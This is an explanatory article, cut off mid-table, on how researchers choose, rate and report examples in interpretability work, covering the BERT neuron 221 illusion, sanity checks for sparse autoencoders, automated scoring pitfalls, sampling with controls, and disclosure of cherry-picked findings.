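BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations that BERT's final layer produces as a summary of the whole sentence, including the activation of neuron 221.

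The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in one model differed across three text collections. On Quora, they were questions about what songs mean, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". In the question-answering passages, they described dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

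Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, but a neuron with one stable meaning should have only one.

### What the annotators saw

To measure how easily such patterns arise, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked random neurons and random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 neurons. For each, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most, then mixed these sets with sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged every set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

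| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns were also no stronger for neurons than for random directions. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions, and about 5 for random sentences.

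These figures give the likelihood ratio for a neuron's list in which both annotators see a pattern. It depends entirely on the alternative:

against ten random sentences: 0.80 / 0.14 ≈ 5.7

against a random direction: 0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98

A reader who starts at 50% should end up 85% sure in the first case and 49% sure in the second. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that the sentences are related to the neuron's activation, but no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction. The claim that BERT has a neuron for song titles needs the second kind of evidence, but a tidy list feels like proof because people instinctively compare it with randomly chosen sentences.

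Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 59% to 93% for neurons, 65% to 93% for random directions, and 4% to 32% for random sentences. The first likelihood ratio could therefore be from about 2 to 14, and the second from about 0.8 to 1.3. Neurons might show patterns slightly more often than random directions, as *Feature Visualization* reported for image models, but even a ratio of 1.3 would be weak evidence. The results also varied between collections. In the novels, both annotators saw a pattern for only three of six neurons and two of six random directions.

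Requiring two annotators to agree made the test considerably stricter. If each split decision counts as half, a single annotator saw a pattern in 84% of the neuron sets and 33% of the random sentence sets, so the ratio drops from 5.7 with two annotators to about 2.6 with one. A researcher who looks through a list alone has no second annotator, and usually also knows that the sentences are top-activating.

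### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame three things: clustering inside the model, narrow datasets, and annotators who see patterns too readily.

Clustering is the main reason the top examples for an arbitrary direction can share an obvious theme. BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so these sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction will therefore probably come mostly from one cluster, even if nobody chose the direction with that cluster in mind.

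A narrow dataset determines which pattern a researcher finds along a given direction in activation space. Quora questions and sentences from novels occupy different regions of that space, so the same direction picks out song lyrics in one dataset and people emptying their pockets in the other. The researchers confirmed this separation by training a simple linear classifier, which could identify the source dataset of most sentences from their activations.

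They also tested the clustering explanation. For each direction, they measured how similar its top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours across all 768 dimensions. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). A concept that grows steadily along a direction could also produce this overlap, but it can't explain why a direction's theme would change with the dataset.

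The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and even when they removed the furthest 10%, so outliers alone don't explain it. On Quora, though, the furthest 1% did fill 48% of all the top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric made 56 of the lists.

The six annotators also introduced some error, as the number of patterns they found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. But pairs of them agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sentence sets, so imagined patterns can't account for most of the 80%. The song pattern in the Quora sentences, for example, was real.

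Even a reader unmoved by vivid examples would have had good reason to think that neuron 221 responded to questions about songs if they had seen only the Quora list. Much of the error came from how the model arranges sentences and from where the researchers got their sentences. Trying a second dataset exposed the error at once, whereas warning readers to distrust a good example would do little to prevent it.

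### Directions that kept their meaning

The study also found evidence that some directions carry the same information everywhere. The researchers ranked the sentences in a collection by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In each collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with the 1.7% (2/5!) expected if the groups were in random order.

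Only 1.9% of combinations changed steadily in all four collections. This figure shouldn't be compared with the 1.7% chance rate, which is for a single collection. A better check is whether the four trends point the same way. If the collections had nothing in common, a combination that was steady in all four would rise in all of them or fall in all of them 12.5% of the time (2 in 16). About 84% of the combinations that were steady in all four did so (1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points).

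At least some neurons track something general, but not the patterns the annotators named. The words involved most often included "can", "is" and "are", along with the quotation mark. This could be partly because some neurons merely track sentence length, since long sentences contain more of every common word. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that top-activating examples are a poor way to find general directions. If a direction mixed ten concepts equally, its top ten sentences might include one for each concept and appear to have no theme.

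### Good scores from untrained networks

Researchers have largely moved on from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, and they often judge the autoencoders' features with automated interpretability scores instead of by eye. This should make the judgment less dependent on the annotator's imagination. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether the scores could at least distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing, much as earlier researchers had done for saliency maps (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

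The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A separate language model described each feature after seeing examples. It then used the description to judge at which of the marked words in new text the feature was really active. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect result would score 1.

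In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. A control in which each word was replaced by fresh noise every time it occurred stayed near 0.5. The paper also lists scores for a few randomly sampled features. The ten of each kind from layers 0 to 16 of the largest model average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for a randomised network that kept its learned word representations, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to show whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is real. In the smaller models, the randomised networks scored relatively low, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

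Text may have enough structure of its own to explain this. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, so the input to a network is already sparse. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few word directions, x = Dz, where D contains the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. A random layer with weights W turns this into:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an autoencoder can still find features that correspond to words. Real layers also apply a nonlinear step, but in small experiments the sparse structure survived this step or became sharper. Heap and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but don't claim to have established the cause.

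A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. The language model described one feature from a randomised network as body parts and things held in the hand. Three of the five examples printed with it contain the phrase "on the other hand". The description still scored 0.92, presumably because a judge looking for hands will notice the word "hand".

The two kinds of network differed in how many distinct words each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features responded to more words in later layers, and some responded to many words and still scored well. Features from the randomised networks mostly responded to one word or a few. Given this difference, the near-equal averages don't prove that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. But because features from the randomised networks scored about as well on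 average, a high average isn't enough to show that features reflect anything the network learned.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and limited what the autoencoder could learn. Training normally adjusts an autoencoder's directions to match the model's features, but in one version the researchers fixed them all at random. In another, they randomised and fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a milder version, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

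The paper compares fully trained autoencoders with handicapped ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score here is a language model's accuracy at sorting 100 text sequences by whether they activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would again score 0.5. A high score such as 0.87, like a tidy list of sentences, can mislead unless it is compared with the result from a handicapped autoencoder. The concept test also searches 73,728 features for the one that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some feature in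 a set that large is bound to match by chance.

These results are less damning than they look in the table, because the closest matches come from the mild version. When the researchers fixed directions completely at random, the share of variance reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. When they fixed the weights that determine when features are active, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

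The mild version also allows more learning than "random" implies, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with it, which is a substantial resemblance. The near-equal scores show that learning beyond that point hardly improves results on these tests, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

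They also ran a test with a known answer. They created 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations, each combining about 20 of them, with some directions far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

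If real autoencoders behave similarly, even a random sample of the features they find could be unrepresentative of what the model contains, because the rarer features would be missing. The percentages may not apply to real features, however, because the artificial directions were independent of each other and real features are not.

### Tests that can tell the difference

Some tests do distinguish learned structure from random structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes a study of language models trained on chess game records. Researchers tried to reconstruct the board position from autoencoder features, and scored 0.85 with the trained model and 0.01 with an untrained model of the same design. Chess suits this test better than ordinary text because the true position is always known.

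In a chess study, the reconstruction score at an early layer was a misleading 0.52, although other tests found little information about the board there. The score was high because many pieces were still on their starting squares, where they were easy to guess. When the researchers excluded those squares, it fell to 0.01.

The survey's other main counterexample is the task in which a model has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. An autoencoder with fixed random directions was markedly worse than a trained one at changing the model's answer through a few edits. Shi and colleagues also note that the fact-editing comparison by Korznikov and colleagues is informative at only one of the three sites they tested, because trained and handicapped autoencoders both scored around 0.5 at the other two.

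Two autoencoders can therefore score nearly the same because the learned directions add little, because the test is too easy, or because neither autoencoder does well. A single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The survey also describes an error that top-activating examples can't reveal. In Google's model Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carries the information that it begins with S. Researchers call this absorption. Every example on the first feature's list can be correct, but the list doesn't show which words are missing. On this spelling task, the average rate of absorption reached about 0.35 in some autoencoders, though the figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

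### Success rates in case studies

Papers that trace a model's computation on individual prompts seldom make it easy to work out how often the method succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this. They judged that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, though they call this difficult to quantify precisely. The figure measures how often the method produced a convincing explanation, but not how many of those explanations were wrong.

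They give a second rate for their study of poetry. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active before the model began the line, and changing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They offer two explanations for the other half: the model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed the relevant features. If the model plans in a share p of poems and the tool detects planning in a share d of those, then:

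p × d ≈ 0.5

If a method finds planning in half of the cases and raises no false alarms, the model could be planning anywhere from half the time to always. It plans half the time if the method detects every instance, and always if the method detects only half of them. A failed trace is therefore not evidence that the model did something else, and a method's success rate doesn't measure how often the model uses a mechanism.

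Their best-known example has held up well. Researchers have found very similar circuitry for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company, according to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such traces. The two-step route through Texas is therefore not a quirk of one model or one team's tools. The finding supports a broader claim about questions of that type, but it doesn't make the method more likely to work on a new prompt.

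Some of the 2026 work starts from a defined set of cases instead of a few successes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures by language models on tests of instruction-following, programming and mathematics, and selects 23 of them (40%) for detailed graph analysis. Because it started from the whole set, the paper could report that the graphs did not sort the failures into clearly separate types, whereas a paper built around its three best graphs might easily have suggested that they did.

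According to Shi and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's 2026 "global workspace" report, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a small component, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Having both a success rate and a control makes this far more informative than one successful swap would have been. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, and outsiders can't easily attempt one because the models are proprietary.

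A method can also succeed on a prompt and still explain only part of what the model does there. In one earlier study in the survey, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted reproduced only about 21% of the behaviour. Another study used the same kind of tracing as the Dallas example on a different model. There, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through parts of the graph that represent the method's own errors. Nobody can label those parts, so a diagram drawn from the remaining 61% can look complete.

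## How to choose, rate and count examples

Researchers can keep using examples and avoid most of these mistakes if they decide beforehand how to choose, rate and count the examples. Each step in the table mainly guards against one of three errors: using an unrepresentative example, giving an example too much weight, or making a claim too broad for its evidence.

| Step | Error it mainly corrects |
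|---|---|
| State the claim and the population it covers | Claim too broad |
| Draw features at random from that population | Unrepresentative example |
| Draw inputs from the whole activation range and several datasets | Unrepresentative example |
| Mix in random controls | Too much weight |
| Have raters judge without knowing which cases are controls | Too much weight |
| Test the description on new inputs, including some that should not activate the feature | Claim too broad |

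Random controls show how often an equally convincing example turns up when there is nothing to find. Without them, even a careful reader has to guess that rate, though readers may still ignore it when it is reported.

### Drawing the features

A random sample supports claims only about the population it was drawn from. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores autoencoders on 100 features drawn "uniformly at random from the pool of interpretable features", meaning those that had already passed filters on their activations and number of contexts. If 40% of an autoencoder's features pass such a filter and 90% of those are clear, we can conclude only that at least 36% of all its features are clear. Even a filter that sounds harmless can remove many features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature cut the number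 of usable features by 51% in one model.

Without a random draw, luck is enough to produce a showcase. If 2% of meaningless directions look striking, a researcher who inspects 200 of them should expect about four striking ones, and the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Random samples also need to be large enough. If 18 of 20 randomly chosen features hold up, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population that would hold up runs from about 68% to 99%. If 90 of 100 hold up, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%.

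A perfect record is also weaker than it looks. To find the highest failure rate, r, that is still reasonably compatible with no failures in 30 features, a researcher can solve:

(1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05

A method that fails on 9.5% of features still has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in a random sample of 30.

Comparisons with controls need even more cases. If 18 of 20 features and 12 of 20 random directions pass the same test, the gap is 30 percentage points. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about 6% of the time even if features and random directions were equally likely to pass.

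Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that researchers who inspect features by hand typically look at around a hundred, although autoencoders usually have between 16,384 and 262,144. A hundred is enough for a rough estimate of how common clear features are, because the margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the autoencoder. But it is far too few to find rare features reliably. If one feature in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a random sample of a hundred has only about a 10% chance of including one.

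Researchers with a limited budget must also choose between rating more features and rating each one more carefully. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, collected judgements on 80 neurons of an image model and simulated smaller studies by discarding some of the data. The average score varied about half as much with 30 fully tested neurons as with all 80 neurons each tested three times on one image. They therefore spent their main budget on more features. Part of the advantage they found for larger samples comes from the simulation itself, because a simulated study of 60 neurons contains three-quarters of the neurons in the full study.

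### Drawing the inputs

Each way of choosing the inputs for a feature hides something. Take an invented neuron that is active on 1,000 texts. The strongest 50 are recipes, the next 250 are football reports, and the weakest 700 have nothing in common. On average, a researcher would see:

| Scheme | Recipes | Football reports | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest texts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
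| 20 random texts | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 from each quarter, ranked by activation | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| The 10 strongest, plus 5 from each quarter | 11 | 5 | 14 |

A sample of only the strongest texts leaves out the football reports, and a random sample contains almost no recipes. Quantile sampling, here taking equal numbers from each quarter of the ranking, gives the same mix on average as random sampling because each quarter contains the same number of texts. It only makes the mix vary less between samples. Including the strongest texts as well adds recipes but overstates their share, so a researcher estimating that share has to correct for the extra texts.

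Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared three of these schemes on more than 500 autoencoder features. One language model wrote a description of each feature from 40 activating examples. Another used the description to judge 100 new activating examples, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not activate the feature. Descriptions based only on top examples scored lower on average. They were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many that activated it weakly. Random and quantile sampling gave very similar scores, as we would expect from the invented neuron.

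Two of their features show how either choice of examples can mislead. Given the top examples of one feature, the language model described it as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that it also responded to "buff" and to *Buffy*, the television series. The broader description raised the accuracy of judging whole texts from 74% to 93%. Another feature responded to food, which was obvious from its top examples. Given examples from the whole range, the language model missed the pattern and produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 89% to 54%, barely better than guessing.

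Paulo and colleagues point out that they would have missed the weakness of descriptions written only from top examples if they had also scored those descriptions only on top examples. A researcher who sees that the twenty texts that activate a feature most strongly are all recipes, and labels the feature "recipes", will probably find more recipes in the next twenty, but this check would miss football reports that activate the feature more weakly.

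*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the schemes. It gives the model writing a description up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test examples come from separate articles. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's, though both could still miss the same errors.

Even a good scheme can give unstable results for individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, then repeated the scoring with a new random draw of activating examples. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means every feature kept its score. Judging whole texts was the most stable of their four scoring methods overall, but its share was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. With three of the methods,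 the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists of ten from 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average.

The averages were much steadier. Across four collections of text, the smaller model's average score for judging whole texts stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A random sample of features may therefore support a claim about the average even when the scores can't identify the best features. If a paper displays its highest-scoring features, they may have ranked highest largely by chance in one draw. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw before relying on any ranking, though they tested only one layer per model and used a single language model as the judge.

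Top examples may also be fragile because they depend on the activation threshold used to select them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that when researchers keep only images above a high threshold, many of those images lie just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and make the feature seem to mean something else. The paper confirms this pattern in an artificial two-dimensional dataset, but this doesn't show how often it happens with real features. Changing the dataset can have a similar effect, as it did for the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song titles.

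### Inputs that should not activate the feature

Activating examples alone can't show that a description is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds only to pets and test it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three descriptions of the neuron would score as follows:

| Description | Activating images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
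|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. A rater who sees only activating images measures the share of those images that fit the description (the first column), and "animal" scores as well as "pet" on that measure.

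Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the scores dropped. Only five methods passed both tests. Scoring only on highly activating inputs failed, as did the common practice of mixing those inputs with random ones.

Random inactive texts make a weak test because most of them have nothing to do with the description. Paulo and colleagues note that most autoencoder features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, a random inactive text will seldom contain the word, so the description "the word bank" will pass the test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

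Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive texts also hide the base rate. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and a description fits 95% of the texts that activate it and 1% of the others. The description is 97% accurate on a balanced test. But among 100,000 ordinary texts, it would fit 95 of the 100 that activate the feature and 999 of the 99,900 that don't, so only about 9% of the texts it fits would activate the feature.

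Inactive examples can help a person or model interpret a feature, as well as test an interpretation of it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, asked a language model which of two similar images activated a visual feature more strongly. For one image model and a dataset of bird photographs, the language model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the images that activated the feature most, and 73.0% after also seeing images with low activation. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of image model and dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The contrast helps when properties tend to occur together, such as a bird's colour and the texture of its feathers. Gu and colleagues sampled 1,000 features at random after excluding those active on more than 0.1% of images and those with more than 20% of their activation on backgrounds, so the gain may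 differ for other features.

### How rating tasks go wrong

Raters can score well on a task without understanding the feature. Several studies of image models have used a test in which people see images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues ran a control that replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carried almost no information about the feature, so participants should have been right about half the time.

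Participants were right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32. They could often work by elimination. If the barely activating images all showed corn, for example, the new image with corn was probably the wrong answer. The 53.6% figure is less certain than its confidence interval of 51.3% to 55.9% suggests, because the calculation treats 1,840 answers from 46 people as independent.

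In the original study, people scored 83% with ResNet-50 and 80% with ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to interpret. Subtracting the control scores leaves about 26 percentage points for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. Another possibility is that people understand the feature on a share u of trials, where they always answer correctly, and do no better than in the control on the rest. If a is their accuracy in the original test and b is their accuracy in the control, then:

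u = (a − b) / (1 − b)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control shows that the original three-point lead isn't good evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier.

Raters' confidence can't replace such a control. In Colin and colleagues' main experiment, people described features from six image models and rated their confidence in each description. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another.

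Language models that rate descriptions need controls too. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores tests in which a language model sees a description and a short text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way the software built these tests revealed the answers. It had cut the activating texts around the strongest activation, which fell on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. Without using the description, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979. The language models scored 0.838, and guessing would score 0.5.

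Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the software had placed the marks on non-activating texts at random, the rule would have scored 0.880. But a rule that only counted the marks still scored 0.969.

The language models may not have used these clues. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each model tested, and the language models rarely followed it in those cases. Chen also found no clear evidence that the clues changed which features scored highest. But a high score on such a test can't show that a description is good when a rule that doesn't use the description scores higher.

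A suitable control is to give each feature another feature's description. Chen did this with texts cut at random positions, which removed the middle-token clue. One commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it had the wrong ones, so it was using the descriptions.

### Choosing images by eye

Some researchers recommend choosing examples by how they look. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a neural network that predicts human brain activity from video. For each of seven brain regions, they synthesised five images that maximised the network's predicted activity there. They report facial features in all five images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. The image with the highest predicted activity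 wasn't clearly the most face-like, so they recommend "selecting representative stimuli by inspection".

This makes the images easier to read. The highest activation can come partly from fine texture that means nothing to a person, so a reader who sees only the image that produces it may miss a real pattern. A clear face also shows readers at once what the researchers think the network has learned.

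The chosen image is much less useful as evidence, however, because the researchers selected it for the property they want to demonstrate. If each image had a 20% chance of looking like a face to someone expecting one, the best of five would look like a face 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The accurate label for an image chosen this way is therefore "clearest", not "representative".

Bladon and Bent reduce the problem by showing all 35 images. They also disclose that they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced, so the other four are better evidence. If each of those four had the same 20% chance of looking like a face, and the images were independent, all four would look like faces only 0.16% of the time. But the 20% is a guess, and someone who knows which region an image belongs to may see faces more readily. It would be easy to run a blind test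 by shuffling the 35 images and asking people who don't know the regions to say what each one shows.

### Finding rare cases and then testing them

The strongest reason not to rely entirely on random draws is that the most important features may be rare. If only one of an autoencoder's 16,384 features tracked deception, a random sample of 100 would miss it 99.4% of the time, while a researcher who followed up a strange example might find it in an afternoon.

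A sample of text can also miss rare features. Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer on 10 million tokens of text, and on average 15% of the features in a layer were never active. That fell to 1% with a dataset closer to the model's training data. They also found a feature that made the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. Researchers who sampled only activating texts would probably have counted it as uninterpretable.

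These are good reasons to search freely, but the results still need a separate test. Researchers can separate exploration, in which they look wherever they like and change their minds, from confirmation, in which they fix a description and a pass mark before seeing new data. In the example of 200 meaningless directions, exploration would turn up about four striking ones. If each had an independent 2% chance of looking striking again, an average of 0.08 would pass confirmation.

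The new data have to differ from the old data in whatever might have caused the illusion. More questions from Quora, for example, would probably have shown BERT's song pattern again. The data also have to be unseen. Chen found that, in one widely used program for scoring descriptions, the description's author had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

Chen's study separates planned tests from findings that came out of the data. After a pilot on 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main test for comparing two language models' predictions and then ran it on 400. The newer model did better, even when Chen left out the 40 pilot neurons. Chen also found that a crude rule based only on the order of the texts beat GPT-4's published predictions, with a correlation of 0.227 against 0.160. Chen labels this result as found afterwards because the idea came from looking at the data.

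Researchers can also sample important features separately from typical ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for the 100 features whose removal does the most damage separately from those for 100 random active features. This way, researchers don't overlook the important features, as they might with a random sample alone, or let them distort the estimate for typical ones.

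A researcher who finds a single deception feature can confirm that it exists without a random sample of other features. The researcher could write down which new texts should activate it, include near misses such as fiction about liars or honest discussions of fraud, and predict how suppressing the feature will change the model's answers. Any of these predictions could fail, even if the original example was the most striking of thousands.

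## What papers should disclose and whether readers can check it

Researchers can choose and test their examples carefully, but readers can't tell unless the paper reports how they did it. To discount a striking example correctly, a reader needs to know:

- how many features, prompts or images the researchers inspected, including any from models or autoencoders they later dropped
- how they chose the example, and whether they settled on that rule before or after looking
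- how many of the inspected cases failed, and in what way
- what a random sample of cases looks like in the same format
- whether the paper claims that something exists or that it is common.

Readers can judge how easily luck could have produced the example if they know how many cases were inspected and how the example was chosen. The failures and the random sample show what an ordinary case looks like, and they matter most when the paper makes a claim about how common something is.

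### One finding reported twice

Suppose a team trains an autoencoder with 16,384 features and finds one that seems to respond to sarcasm. A bad report might read:

> Our autoencoder uncovers rich, human-like concepts. For example, feature 2,207 detects sarcasm. It is strongly active on "Oh good, another meeting" and inactive on "The meeting starts at ten."

Both observations may be true, but readers can't tell whether the team looked at three features or all 16,384. The first sentence is also a prevalence claim that rests on one case. A better report might read:

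> We trained three autoencoders and kept the most accurate one before looking at any features. We then inspected the 300 features that were most active on a set of sarcastic reviews. Four seemed to respond to sarcasm, and we show the clearest, feature 2,207. It was active on 61 of 100 new sarcastic texts and 9 of 100 new sincere ones. Two of the other three did no better than chance. The appendix shows 20 features drawn at random. We claim that this autoencoder has a feature that responds to sarcasm, not that such features are common.

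This version is longer and less exciting, but readers can use its numbers to check the claim. The feature is 61 / 9 ≈ 6.8 times as likely to be active on a sarcastic text as on a sincere one. If one text in 20 is sarcastic, only about 26% of the texts that activate the feature will be sarcastic, so the claim that it "detects sarcasm" was too strong.

### Why authors favour examples

Authors have good reasons to write the short version, since examples are easy to follow and space is limited. They may also do it to make their results look stronger. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) asked 145 academic researchers to tell government policymakers how large an effect a published study had found. Each researcher chose a number and a word, such as "modest" or "substantial", and then said which they would rather send. Some could earn a bonus if the policymaker's estimate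 was accurate, while others were more likely to earn one the higher the estimate was.

Researchers preferred the word to the number 13% of the time when they were paid for accuracy and 41% of the time when they were paid for persuasion. The persuasion group's numbers were 13% larger than the accuracy group's, and its words implied effects 49% larger, based on what a separate group of researchers took each word to mean. The policymakers' estimates were 22% higher.

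A second experiment, with 1,000 members of the public, suggests that people who want to persuade like words because words are imprecise. Some participants had to describe a probability with either an exact figure or a ten-point range. If the true probability is 57%, "60%" is a lie, but "between 55 and 65%" is true and still pulls the recipient's estimate upwards. An incentive to persuade made people 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Telling recipients about the sender's incentive hardly helped them correct for it.

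Musolff and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that persuaders prefer stories to statistics, but the experiments compared numbers with single words and ranges, so applying it to examples takes a further inference. A showcase feature does resemble the ten-point range, because it is true and consistent with many different prevalences, so an author can use it to suggest a high prevalence without asserting one.

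Thaler and colleagues caution that their data don't show how often researchers face such incentives in practice. Most of the researchers in their study were also reluctant to misstate a number. Even when they had an incentive to persuade, 75% of their figures were no more than 10% above the truth. This reluctance is a good reason to require counts, because an author who would comfortably call an autoencoder's features "largely interpretable" may be unwilling to write that 90 of 100 were clear when only 52 were.

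### When selection looks like chance

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an auditor could detect undisclosed selection by examining the example closely. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have altered a model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €3,000 more". It explains a model's behaviour, not its internals, but it raises the same problem, because many explanations may be valid and the provider shows only one.

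Their definition starts from the set of explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce for a case x. A utility function, u(x, e), scores each explanation e, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if:

rank(e) > 1

In other words, the provider could have given an explanation that ranks higher by its own standard. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it also covers honest mistakes.

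Hinns and colleagues illustrate it with an invented bank that has refused a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are three of the five changes that would have got her the loan:

| Change | Features changed | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
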